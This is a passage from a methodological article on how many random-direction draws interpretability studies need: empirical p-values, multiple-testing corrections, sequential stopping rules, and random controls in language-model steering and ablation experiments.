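Many researchers report b/m instead, which is too small. With 20 draws, a feature that behaves like a random draw gets b/m ≤ 0.05 9.5% of the time, because b is 0 or 1 in 2 cases out of 21. With five draws, it gets a p-value of zero one time in six. The error matters most in large screens. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and a zero stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. Screening 16,000 sparse autoencoder directions with 1,000 random draws each would give about 16 zeros even if every direction behaved like a random draw.

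The extra 1 counts the feature's own result as one of the draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the equivalent point, under stated conditions, that the plain ratio is correct once the original data are included among the permutations.

The formula assumes that if the feature's direction is no different from a random one, its result is equivalent to one more random draw. Choosing the direction for its large effect breaks this assumption. Suppose researchers test 50 candidate directions, keep the one with the largest effect and compare it with 19 random directions. Even if all 50 candidates were random, the one they kept would beat all 19 draws 72% of the time (50/69). A fair control has to repeat the selection, so that each draw is the strongest of 50 random directions.

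### The smallest p-value a control can reach

The p-value cannot be less than 1/(m + 1), since b cannot be less than zero. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 draws, 0.01 requires at least 99, and 0.001 requires at least 999. With five draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, however large the feature's effect.

Testing several features raises the minimum. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so eight tests at an overall level of 0.05 each need a p-value of 0.00625 or lower. That requires at least 1/0.00625 − 1 = 159 draws per test. In general, n tests at an overall level α need at least n/α − 1 draws each. Holm's method also multiplies the smallest p-value by n, so it needs the same minimum number of draws. It is less strict for the other p-values, multiplying the next smallest by n − 1, and so on.

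The experiments on steering against sycophancy used 320 draws of each of three kinds, just above the 299 needed to correct for three tests at a limit of 0.01. The study of features that suppress personal data had too few draws for this correction. Its best features beat all 20 directions from the same dictionary, which gives p = 1/21 = 0.048, but it examined 36 combinations of model, layer and data type. Correcting for that many tests at a limit of 0.05 would take 719 draws per test.

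*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) trained probes on five models' representations of sentences that ranged from despair to serenity, then repeated the training 200 times with shuffled labels. The arithmetic is the same as for random directions. All ten tests gave p = 1/201 = 0.00498, the smallest value possible with 200 shuffles. That just meets the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, 0.005, and would have missed the threshold for eleven. The p-values are identical because no shuffle matched the real result in any test, so they do not show whether the evidence was stronger in some tests than in others. Comparing its strength would require the distance between each result and its shuffles.

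### Why the minimum is rarely enough

A researcher who runs 19 draws can reach a p-value of 0.05 only if none of them matches the feature. Suppose the feature's effect is larger than 98% of random draws, so q = 0.02. The chance that all 19 draws fall short is 0.98¹⁹, or 68%. In the other 32% of cases, at least one draw matches the feature, so the feature fails the test despite its unusually large effect. With 99 draws, the feature passes if no more than four draws match it, which happens about 95% of the time.

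The table gives the percentage of experiments in which a feature passes at 0.05:

| Share of random draws that match the feature (q) | 19 draws | 99 draws | 999 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 99.7 | over 99.9 |
| 2% | 68 | 95 | over 99.9 |
| 4% | 46 | 64 | 93 |
| 6% | 31 | 28 | 8 |
| 10% | 14 | 3 | under 0.1 |

With unlimited draws, the features in the first three rows would always pass and those in the last two never would. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) uses the term *resampling risk* for the chance that a finite number of draws gives a different verdict from an unlimited number. When this risk is high, rerunning the same control with another random seed may reverse the conclusion.

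When a result's true p-value is close to the threshold, even a large number of random draws can give the wrong verdict. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, calculate that a result with a true p-value of 0.06 passes at 0.05 about 7.8% of the time with 1,000 draws. The guarantee that the test errs only 5% of the time still holds, because it averages over all the results that a feature with no special effect could produce. For one particular feature, the result is already fixed, so whether it passes depends only on which random directions are drawn. Stoepker and Castro argue that many researchers would find this much dependence on chance unacceptable.

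Reporting b and m lets readers judge the risk. If none of m draws matches the feature, the data are compatible (at the 95% level) with any q up to 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m for large m. The limit is 3% for 99 draws, 15% for 19, and 45% for five. So even if a feature beats all five random draws, nearly half of all random draws might still match it.

A few draws can more easily show that a feature is ordinary than that it is unusual. If a feature beat 95% of all possible random draws, two or more draws out of five would match or beat it only 2.3% of the time. Two such draws are therefore good evidence that the feature doesn't stand out from random directions of that kind.

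### The mean, the spread and the tail

Some studies use random draws to describe what random interventions do, without testing a particular feature. The number of draws needed then depends on what is being described.

Estimating the average effect takes the fewest draws. If results vary between draws with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over m draws is σ/√m. That is about 45% of σ with five draws, 22% with 20 and 10% with 100.

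Estimating the spread takes more draws than estimating the average. When results are roughly normal, the standard error of a standard deviation estimated from m draws is about σ/√(2(m − 1)), which is 35% of σ with five draws, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100. With five draws, the estimate falls between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value 95% of the time. A feature that appears to lie three standard deviations from the random average might therefore lie only one true standard deviation away.

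Rare draws can matter most, since just one can cause false irrelevance. If a share r of draws falls in some tail, the chance of seeing at least one of them in m draws is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. A 95% chance takes 29 draws for a 10% tail, 59 for a 5% tail and 299 for a 1% tail. In the earlier example, only one in 341 sets of three neurons includes the dominant neuron, so a 95% chance of drawing it takes about 1,020 draws. Looking for dominant neurons directly takes less work in that situation.

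Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline*, a guideline for interpretability studies, calls for testing 100 random unit vectors and reporting the mean, standard deviation and 95th percentile of their results. A hundred draws are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation well, but the percentile estimate remains rough, since the fifth-largest result could easily lie at the true 90th or 98th percentile. The guideline's example compares a circuit's score of 0.48 with a random average of 0.44 and treats the 0.04 gap as noise. Whether the gap is noise depends on the standard deviation of the random scores, which the example leaves blank. If it were 0.01, the gap would be four standard deviations.

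A common mistake is to judge a feature's distance from the random average against the standard error of that average instead of the spread of individual draws. The standard error shrinks as draws are added, so with enough draws almost any feature differs "significantly" from the average, even if a third of random directions have a larger effect.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an early method that uses repeated random runs, has a related weakness. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). TCAV finds a direction for a concept such as "striped" by training a classifier to separate images of the concept from random images. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images, zebras for example, for which a small step along that direction raises the network's score for the class. Kim and colleagues repeated the training,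 typically 500 times, with different random images each time, then used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

Repeating the run with different random images is clearly better than a single run, because it prevents one odd set of images from deciding the result. But the t-test only checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would be more than four standard errors above 0.5, although single runs would often score below 0.5. To learn whether "striped" matters more than an arbitrary concept, one has to compare its scores with the spread of scores for directions trained only on random images.

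### Stopping early when runs are expensive

A hundred interventions on a large model can take a lot of compute, and most of it is unnecessary for a feature whose effect is clearly ordinary. *Sequential Monte Carlo p-values* (Besag and Clifford, 1991) proposes drawing one direction at a time and stopping as soon as h draws have had an effect at least as large as the feature's, or after a maximum of T draws. If the h-th such draw is draw number t, the p-value is h/t. If there are only b such draws after all T, with b less than h, the p-value is the usual (b + 1)/(T + 1).

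With h = 5 and T = 99, this rule gives the same significance decisions at the 0.05 level as a fixed set of 99 draws. Five matches within 99 draws give a p-value of at least 5/99, just above 0.05, and four or fewer give at most 5/100. The rule needs fewer draws on average because it stops early on ordinary features. For example, a feature that half of all random draws would match needs about ten draws on average. Across all features that behave like random draws, the average is between 19 and 20 draws instead of 99.

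The p-value is valid only if the researcher follows the stopping rule. Suppose someone runs 19 draws and, if the p-value is above 0.05, adds another 20 and tests again. A feature that behaves like a random draw will pass one of the two tests 6.2% of the time, and further extensions raise that rate.

Fischer and Ramdas remove this restriction by treating the control as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each draw on whether the feature will beat it, at odds that are fair if the feature's direction is no different from a random one. In that case, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can stop when the money reaches $20 and report a result at the 0.05 level, or stop earlier for any reason and report a p-value of one divided by the largest sum reached so far.

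The boldest strategy stakes everything on the feature each time. It reaches $20 after 19 wins in a row and goes bankrupt at the first loss, so it has the same 32% risk of missing a feature with q = 0.02 as a fixed set of 19 draws. A more cautious strategy sets its bets as if q were 1/55. The sum after T draws and b losses is then

(T + 1) C(T, b) (1/55)ᵇ (54/55)ᵀ⁻ᵇ,

which passes $20 after 44 draws without a loss or 53 draws with one. In return, any feature with q below 1/55 (about 1.8%) is certain to pass eventually. In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations, their best strategies stopped sooner than Besag and Clifford's rule, both for real effects and for null ones, without losing power.

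Besag and Clifford's rule saves little on strong features. With h = 5 and T = 99, even a feature that no draw matches needs at least 95 draws before its success at 0.05 is certain. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) shows that the rule can save more when a feature turns out to need a less strict threshold than planned. At any point, a researcher may report the p-value that would result if every further draw beat the feature, which after t draws with b losses is h/(t + h − b). Suppose a researcher studying many features sets h = 10, equivalent to 999 draws at a threshold of 0.01, but one feature turns out to need only 0.05. That feature can pass after 190 draws plus one for each loss, whereas a fixed plan of 999 draws could not guarantee the same result before draw 950.

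### 500 random ablations in one study

Very few studies run enough draws to show the whole spread. Ranka and Chopra (2026) did so for one experiment in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*. They studied image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures, using 35 illusions in which two patches of the same colour look different because of their surroundings. In one layer near the middle of the network, 140 of the 512 channels (feature maps, roughly the image-network counterpart of neurons) responded quite differently to the two patches. When Ranka and Chopra set those channels to zero, the difference between the patches in a nearby layer shrank by 43.8%.

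They then zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels. This reduced the illusion signal by 4.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6%. For 95% of the sets, the effect ranged from a 21.4% increase to a 28.2% reduction.

A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put 95% of draws between −20.0% and 29.4%, close to the reported range, so it is a reasonable guide to what a single draw would have shown. If the selected channels had a true effect of 15%, the gap from the random average would be 10.3 points, or 0.82 standard deviations. A single random draw would have a larger effect than the selected channels about 21% of the time. About a third of single draws would be negative, making the ratio of the selected channels' effect to the random effect meaningless.

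The observed effect was much larger than 15%, but its exact size is unclear. Ranka and Chopra report that it was 2.70 standard deviations above the random average, which implies an effect of 4.7 + 2.70 × 12.6 = 38.7%. An effect of 43.8% would be 3.10 standard deviations above. Two other figures support the lower value. They describe the effect as 8.3 times the random average, which gives 39%, and report that it shrank by about 43% to 21.8% under cross-validation, which implies a starting value of about 38%. The comparison with random sets also lists subgroups of 104 and 81 channels, while the main analysis lists 84 and 56. The two analyses may have used different selections of channels, and if the larger selection had 185 channels, random sets of 140 would be too small to match it. Ranka and Chopra do not explain the differences.

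The empirical p-value was 0.008, which means that three or four of the 500 random sets did at least as well. Either count supports the same verdict. A feature like this would pass at the 0.05 level about 86% of the time with 19 draws and almost always with 99. The remaining draws, roughly 400, mainly help to describe the tail of the random distribution.

How the channels were selected is a more serious concern than the number of draws. Ranka and Chopra chose the 140 channels and measured their effect on the same 35 images, which gave those channels an advantage over the random sets. When they chose the channels on 34 images and tested them on the one left out, the median reduction was 21.8%. By the normal approximation, about 9% of random sets would do at least as well. When they split the images into five groups, the median was 8.7%, which more than a third of random sets would exceed. These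 percentages are rough because they compare medians over held-out images with results averaged over all 35. A fair control would score the random sets on the same held-out images. Without it, the evidence that these channels are special is weaker than p = 0.008 suggests, and drawing another 500 random sets would not strengthen it.

Another part of the same study uses far fewer draws, with only five random sets at each noise level. Ranka and Chopra conclude that the illusion channels have little influence on the finished image, partly because zeroing them in a later layer disturbed the image 9–14% less than zeroing random channels did, at the two main noise levels. They report only the average of the five random sets, not the spread. If random sets varied as much here as in the first experiment, a 9–14% difference would be ordinary. Even if zeroing the illusion channels disturbed the image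 less than zeroing any of the five random sets, the p-value at a single noise level could be no lower than 0.17.

The study also shows how to correct for many tests with fewer draws. Ranka and Chopra looked for the illusion signal in 246 combinations of layer and noise level. A Bonferroni correction would need at least 4,919 draws for each combination. Instead, they shuffled the labels of the two patches 10,000 times and recorded only the strongest result across all 246 combinations each time. This way, one set of shuffles covers every test, and 99 shuffles would be enough to reach a p-value of 0.01. The strongest real result, an effect size of 1.75, far exceeded the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.69. However, it came from a noise level that Ranka and Chopra exclude from their main claims because background gradients there create spurious differences. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely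 explanation, but it doesn't rule out this kind of artefact.

### When a few draws are enough

Which random draw is used matters less as the gap between the feature and the random average grows. If the gap is one standard deviation, a single random draw beats the feature 16% of the time. This falls to 2.3% at two standard deviations and about 0.1% at three.

The gap was this large for many methods in *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2027), which compared eight methods for choosing the most useful input variables from a dataset, such as genes or pixels, with 100 random selections on 23 datasets. On most datasets, the random selections performed similarly. For some sets of images, almost any selection let a classifier do nearly as well as possible. On the seven image datasets, choosing the pixels with the highest variance did worse than random selection, mostly by more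 than five standard deviations, so one random selection would have been enough to reveal the problem.

The spread was wider when the methods kept only 0.5% to 10% of the variables, with the best and worst random selections differing by up to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 100 draws from a normal distribution, the best and worst are typically five standard deviations apart, so a gap of 0.2 implies a standard deviation of about 0.04. Rajabinasab and colleagues conclude that a single random selection is not a reliable baseline in this range and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over many runs.

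Two features of the study make the spread smaller than it would be in a representation intervention. Each score averages the results for 20 selection sizes, which reduces the effect of chance at any one size. Rajabinasab and colleagues also trained a new classifier on every selection instead of using a frozen head. The study is good evidence that random baselines can be stable, but it doesn't justify using a single draw in a keep-only test.

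The difficulty is that researchers need several draws to find out whether one would have been enough. If random results are roughly normal, a short pilot can settle the matter. Let s be the standard deviation of m draws. A new random draw differs from their average by a multiple of s that follows a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, stretched by √(1 + 1/m). A feature stands out at a given level if its gap from the average exceeds these multiples of s:

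| Draws | Gap needed at 0.05 | Gap needed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Very many | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The t-test can reach a p-value of 0.01 with five draws, while the empirical p-value needs at least 99. But the t-test relies on the tails of a distribution, which can't be checked with five draws. It suits the removal of a few random directions from a wide layer, where results vary little. When Jiang removed the subspace that encodes a task's state from two pretrained models, the models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of the same size. Random draws could not plausibly vary enough to close gaps that large. The t-test is risky for keep-only interventions, where accuracy is often skewed or stuck near chance, and for random neurons in a layer with outliers.

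Researchers with a fixed amount of computation can often run more draws by testing each on fewer items. Running a feature and five draws on 4,000 test items takes as much computation as running the feature and 99 draws on 240 items. The empirical p-value remains valid with fewer items if the feature and all the draws use the same ones, but the scores are less precise. An accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 2.6 points on 240 items, which is precise enough to detect a drop of 15 points but not a drop of one.

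### Draws needed for each kind of claim

The table applies to draws that are independent and of a kind that suits the claim. Independence rules out curves that add new random directions to earlier ones, and covariance-matched directions that nearly all point the same way. The table also assumes that the researchers chose the feature before seeing its effect, or repeated the selection for every draw, and that they use a one-sided test for a larger effect than random. The rows on the average, the spread and the t-test assume roughly normal results.

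For tests based on the empirical p-value, the minimum number of draws is the smallest at which a feature can pass if no draw matches it. The advisable number is the smallest at which a feature can pass with up to four matches. With that many draws, a feature passes about 95% of the time if the true share of random draws that match it is 40% of the threshold, such as 2% for a threshold of 5%.

| Claim | Minimum draws | Advisable draws |
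|---|---|---|
| The average effect of a random intervention | 5 | 20 |
| The spread of random results | 20 | 100 |
| Whether random draws sometimes have an extreme effect (a 10% tail) | 29, to see one with 95% probability | 100, to see at least five with 98% probability |
| The feature exceeds random draws, one test at 0.05 | 19 | 99 |
| The feature exceeds random draws, one test at 0.01 | 99 | 499 |
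| Eight features, overall level 0.05, Bonferroni | 159 each | 799 each |
| n features, overall level α, Bonferroni | n/α − 1 each | 5n/α − 1 each |
| The feature lies far outside a roughly normal spread, t-test at 0.05 | 5, with a gap of at least 2.3 standard deviations | 20, with a gap of at least 1.8 |

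## Random directions in language-model steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector of chosen length and sign at a chosen layer, usually at every token the model generates. The outcome is often a whole text, and when the model samples its words, the text differs each time even without steering. The results of a random control therefore vary both because random directions differ from one another and because texts generated with the same direction differ.

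### Adding a vector is a bigger change than removing a direction

*From Behavior to Mechanism* used both interventions on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which sometimes asks for clarification instead of answering a request. It fitted a direction for this behaviour on 50 prompts and added it at layer 40 while the model responded to 50 others. The model asked for clarification in 0% of responses at a strength of −12, 40% at 0, and 86% at +12.

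The study used a random control only for removal. Projecting out a random direction left the behaviour almost unchanged, although it altered the text of 42 of 50 responses in one set and 44 of 50 in the other. Llama always output its most likely next word in these runs, so a tiny shift that changes one close choice can alter all the text that follows. The altered responses do confirm that the removal affected the output.

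Removing a random direction does not change the behaviour, but this can't serve as a control for steering because removal changes the representations much less. The representations at layer 40 have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, so the component along a random direction is typically about 12.1/√8,192, or 0.13. The strongest steering vector had a length of 12, about 90 times as much. Adding a random vector of that length might change the behaviour, but the study reports no random control for the added vectors. Its evidence for steering is that the effect rises steadily with strength and that the two signs have opposite effects.

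### 2,400 stories and one random direction

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested a random vector at full strength. They asked whether a language model carries information about a story's events before it writes them. They first trained probes on 2,000 stories written by four models. The probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was, but they outperformed predictions from the text alone only for the next event.

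Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct using a direction derived from the weights of the probe for whether the next event would be social, meaning a change in a relationship or in social structure. They intervened at layer 27, from the last token of the prompt "Write a long story" onwards. They compared four conditions: no steering, adding the probe's direction, subtracting it, and adding a random direction of the same length that was orthogonal to the probe's.

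They ran each condition at six strengths with 100 seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling of words, producing 2,400 stories. Another language model, with no information about the conditions, identified the main events in each story. They then calculated the percentage of each story's events that were social, counting a story without events as zero, and averaged these percentages over stories.

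The table gives the change in percentage points from no steering. Strength is in multiples of the standard deviation of ordinary representations along the probe's direction. The first four values for the random direction come from subtracting one reported comparison from another.

| Strength | Probe's direction added | Probe's direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.36 | +1.13 | +1.55 |
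| 2 | +1.58 | −2.36 | −1.95 |
| 4 | +5.85 | −5.62 | −2.75 |
| 8 | +3.60 | −13.69 | −3.05 |
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | −6.58 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | −7.81 |

The random direction clearly had an effect at the two highest strengths. The 95% interval ran from −11.16 to −1.92 points at strength 16 and from −12.85 to −2.66 points at strength 32. The p-values, 0.0072 and 0.0036, would remain significant after correcting for the six strengths tested.

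With the random vector, the model still wrote normal stories, but fewer of the events were social, so the lower score was not due to incoherent or repetitive text. At strength 16, no story was incoherent or without events, and the average number of events was 9.00, against 9.14 without steering. The average number of social events fell from 3.61 to 2.92. At strength 32, one of the 100 stories was disruptively repetitive, and the average number of social events fell from 3.67 to 2.99.

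At strength 16, adding the probe's direction gave a score 23.70 points above the random direction's, and subtracting it gave a score 17.78 points below. At strength 32, the gaps grew to 33.88 and 24.88 points, but adding the probe's direction also produced seven stories without events and eight with disruptive repetition. The effect was broader than intended, since adding the direction reduced the shares of events that changed a character's mind or the physical world.

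### How the random vector's sign affects the verdict

At strength 8, adding the probe's direction raised the score by 3.60 points over no steering, which was not significant (p = 0.153). The score was 6.65 points higher than with the random direction, which was significant (p = 0.0063), but nearly half of that difference arose because the random direction lowered the score.

The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, and Jung and colleagues only added theirs. If subtracting it had the opposite effect, a researcher who drew the reverse vector would have seen a rise of about 3 points, and the probe's advantage at strength 8 would have been about half a point. At strength 16, the probe's advantage would have shrunk from 23.70 to about 10.5 points when the probe vector was added and grown from 17.78 to about 31 points when it was subtracted.

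However, subtracting the random vector might not have had the opposite effect. A vector can change a score by pushing the representation in a particular direction, which reverses with the sign, or by disturbing the model in general, which may not. If both signs are run, half the difference between the two score changes estimates the part that reverses, and half their sum estimates the part that doesn't. For the probe's direction at strength 16, these are 20.7 and −3.6 points. Some of the random vector's −6.58 may therefore be general disturbance, but checking this would require a run with the opposite sign.

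In the pilot experiment, adding and subtracting the probe's direction at strength 16 each lowered Gemma-4-31B-it's score by 23.67 points, because every story in both conditions was incoherent and had no events. A random vector of the same length produced no such failures. Researchers who had only subtracted the probe's direction and compared it with the random one could have reported suppressing social events. Jung and colleagues avoided this error by requiring the two signs to move the score in opposite directions.

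### A hundred texts are one sample of direction

The 100 seeds make it fairly certain what this random vector does to OLMo's stories. Neither the seeds nor the six strengths show what another random vector would do, because they all used the same one. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control and does not describe the effects of arbitrary directions.

Let σ_D be the standard deviation of the true effects of different random directions, and σ_S the standard deviation between texts generated with the same direction. If a researcher averages the effects of m random directions with n separate texts for each, the variance of the average is

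σ_D²/m + σ_S²/(mn).

With one direction, this becomes σ_D² + σ_S²/n. Increasing n shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged.

The interval at strength 16 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points for 100 seeds, so σ_S is about 24 points for a single pair of steered and unsteered stories. The experiment cannot estimate σ_D, so suppose that it is 5 points:

| Random directions | Pairs of stories for each | Standard deviation of the average effect |
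|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 |

Spreading the original 100 pairs over ten directions cuts the standard deviation nearly in half, while using ten times as many stories barely reduces it.

Using the same seeds in every condition does not solve this. It also removes less noise than expected, because the rest of a story can diverge once steering changes a single word. Even the unsteered stories were not fully reproducible. When Jung and colleagues regenerated them for each strength with the same seeds, the average score was 39.46% in one run and 41.03% in another. The average story length also changed, so the stories themselves differed, not just their labels.

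The margin over one random direction is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the measured effects of random directions follow a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation were 10.4 points, the probe's rise of 17.13 points at strength 16 would be at the edge of the top 5%, and a single random direction would produce a rise or fall of 6.58 points or less 47% of the time. If it were 14.8 points, the probe's fall of 24.36 points would be at the edge of the bottom 5%, and a random effect that small would occur 34% of the time. The one random result is therefore compatible with a spread wide enough to make the probe's effects borderline.

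Such a wide spread may be unlikely, and other evidence from the experiment favours the probe. Jung and colleagues predicted which sign would raise the score, and both signs had large effects in the predicted directions at the two highest strengths. However, they had chosen OLMo after it behaved this way in a pilot, and the main experiment reused all 30 of the pilot's seeds.

The experiment could have measured the spread across random directions with the same 400 stories per strength, using 20 each for the probe's direction and 19 random ones. The scores of individual stories appear to have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so an average over 20 stories would have a standard error of about 3.8. If σ_D were 5 points, the measured random results would have a standard deviation of about 6.3, and an effect of 17 points would be 2.7 standard deviations above their average. The probe's direction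 would need as many stories as each random one because the spread of the random results includes the sampling noise of a 20-story average.

### What three other controls can support

Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B to decline more or fewer questions. As a control, they steered along random directions at strengths up to 32 and saw no clear, systematic change in how often the model declined. The random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the abstention directions, as expected in 2,560 dimensions, where the typical cosine is 1/√2,560, or about 0.02.

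The control used one run, while the main experiments averaged three runs with different seeds. This weakness is limited because the run covers 128 questions that the model should decline and 128 that it should answer. A rate measured on 128 questions has a standard error of at most about 4.4 percentage points, which it reaches when the rate is near 50%. Repeating the run would reduce this error but would not test any more random directions.

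The number of random directions matters more, and Itai and colleagues do not state it. Their notation gives the random vector a separate label for each layer and each of the three reasons for declining. If they reused one vector throughout, the control contains a single draw. If they drew a new vector for every label, it contains dozens, though no two are for the same layer and reason.

Itai and colleagues compared strengths at the layer where adding and subtracting the abstention direction gave the most different results. Some of that difference may be due to chance. With about 35 layers to choose from and rates near 50%, sampling noise alone could produce a largest gap of about 13 percentage points in a single run. The best layer should therefore be selected for each random direction in the same way.

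Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used five fixed random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to the length of the steering direction. They subtracted the average effect of these vectors from the effect of steering. They measured the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, which involves no sampling of text.

Subtracting the random directions' average effect is a useful correction when any disturbance tends to favour a particular answer. With five draws, variation between directions adds σ_D²/5 to the variance of the corrected effect. But the corrected effect doesn't show how often a single random direction would do as well as the steering direction, which requires comparing the steering direction with each of the five random ones. Gao and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the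 test questions, not the random directions, so an effect of 4.63 with an interval from 4.59 to 4.67 is precise only for those five vectors.

No number of random draws could have revealed Gao and colleagues' main finding. They computed a direction from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same direction. If the direction encoded the judgment, it should have favoured the answer with the right meaning, whatever its letter.

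The direction mostly favoured the original letters over the intended meaning. Over the five new assignments, its effect on the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13 after subtracting the random average, while its effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The direction was far more effective than random vectors, but mostly at promoting a letter. On a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, however, it followed the meaning more closely than the letters.

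| Study | Random directions | What the control supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | One, added at six strengths with 100 seeds | The probe's direction has a different effect from that particular vector |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | One removed per set of 50 prompts | Removing the fitted direction matters more than removing that random one |
| Itai and colleagues | Number unstated, one run | The random vectors they tried had no obvious systematic effect |
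| Gao and colleagues | Five, averaged | The effect exceeds the average effect of those five disturbances |

A random-direction control scored on multiple-choice answers may not apply to generated text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions for Llama-2 in both formats. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on free responses, where the average change was −0.13 with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The sycophancy direction did not increase sycophantic multiple-choice answers but raised sycophancy in free responses by 1.11. The effect of a random direction could also differ this much between formats, so a claim about generated text needs random draws scored on generated text.

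### When random directions steer successfully

Random directions have also had effects in experiments other than the one on OLMo. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates representations instead of adding a vector to them, found that one of six models responded erratically to random directions. In 2026, researchers reported steering successfully along random directions when they set the strength separately for each context.

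The second finding is less surprising than it may seem. By the earlier formula for small steering changes, adding c times a direction v changes the behaviour score by about c(v·g), where g is the prompt's sensitivity vector. A random v is almost never exactly perpendicular to g, so a researcher can produce any small change in the score by choosing a suitable c, positive or negative.

Because g differs between prompts, a random direction applied at one fixed strength c tends to raise the score for some prompts and lower it for others, and these effects partly cancel. Choosing c separately for each prompt removes the cancellation, but the researcher is then supplying the correct sign and size, so the success comes partly from the choice of c.

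In 2,560 dimensions, the median random direction needs a vector about 75 times as long as would be enough along g. A feature direction with a cosine of 0.3 to g needs one only about 3.3 times as long. The approximation may fail and the text may become incoherent long before a random vector reaches 75 times the length. But random directions can have sizeable effects at shorter lengths. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the 95th percentile of the effects of isotropic random directions was more than half the effect of the steering direction.

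Showing that a direction steers a model is therefore weak evidence that the direction is special. A stronger claim is that it steers at a single fixed strength across many prompts, with a sign predicted in advance, and disturbs the model less than random directions that produce the same effect. Experimenters can test each part of this claim against random draws.

Random directions need the same tuning of strength and layer as the feature's direction, and both kinds of direction need new texts for the final measurement. In the story experiment, the scores of individual stories vary by about 17 points. If a researcher generates one story at each of six strengths and keeps the best, that story will score about 21 points above average even if steering has no effect. Generating new stories at the chosen strength removes this advantage for both the feature's direction and the random ones.

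## What it takes to say that a feature is not used

A network may use a feature even if removing it has no more effect than removing random directions, including when the researcher tests 10,000 of them. More draws give a better estimate of how often a random direction has as large an effect, but they don't change what the researcher removed to test the feature.

The removal may have taken out too little. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from single layers of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers above. When they removed the tags from one of the first seven layers and the word was not masked, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their accuracy without the removal. The later layers had recovered the tags from information that the removal missed, such as patterns a linear probe can't read.

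The network may also hold other copies of the feature. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much information BERT's fourth layer carries about a word's depth in its sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the representation carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information) and the second half 2.6, but the two together carried only 2.7.

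An ordinary probe can rely on one copy of a feature while the network relies on another. Tucker and colleagues therefore built *dropout probes*, which lose a random part of their input at each training step and so have to learn every copy. They then used both kinds of probe to edit BERT's representations towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's predictions, but edits guided by dropout probes shifted the predictions towards words that fitted the chosen reading. Dropout probes also gave evidence that a question-answering version of BERT uses syntax, where an earlier method had found none.

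The probe's direction may also be a poor one to remove. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, and converting the weights back to the original scale gives larger weights to coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found that the representations varied no more along the probe's direction for parity than along a random one. Removing that direction eliminated only 0.02% of the model's accuracy above chance, but this doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

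Finally, the test may be too noisy. On 1,000 items, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points, so a small real drop can easily go unnoticed.

### Deleting one direction and refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* shows how completely a removal can miss its target. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network: transformers, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a running state along the sequence. Each learned three tasks from 50,000 sequences of 40 symbols. The tasks were parity, bracket depth and S₃, in which the model tracks how a series of moves has rearranged three objects. Jiang trained each network from four seeds and also fine-tuned three pretrained models with 130 to 410 million parameters.

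Jiang fitted a linear probe for the task's answer, projected out its direction and ran the rest of the network. In the main tests, Jiang compared the resulting drop in performance with the drops from removing 500 random directions, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. After Holm's correction for eight tests, every p-value was at most 0.02. A further control used 200 random directions, chosen from 10,000 because the representations varied about as much along them as along the probe's direction. Removing any of these barely reduced performance.

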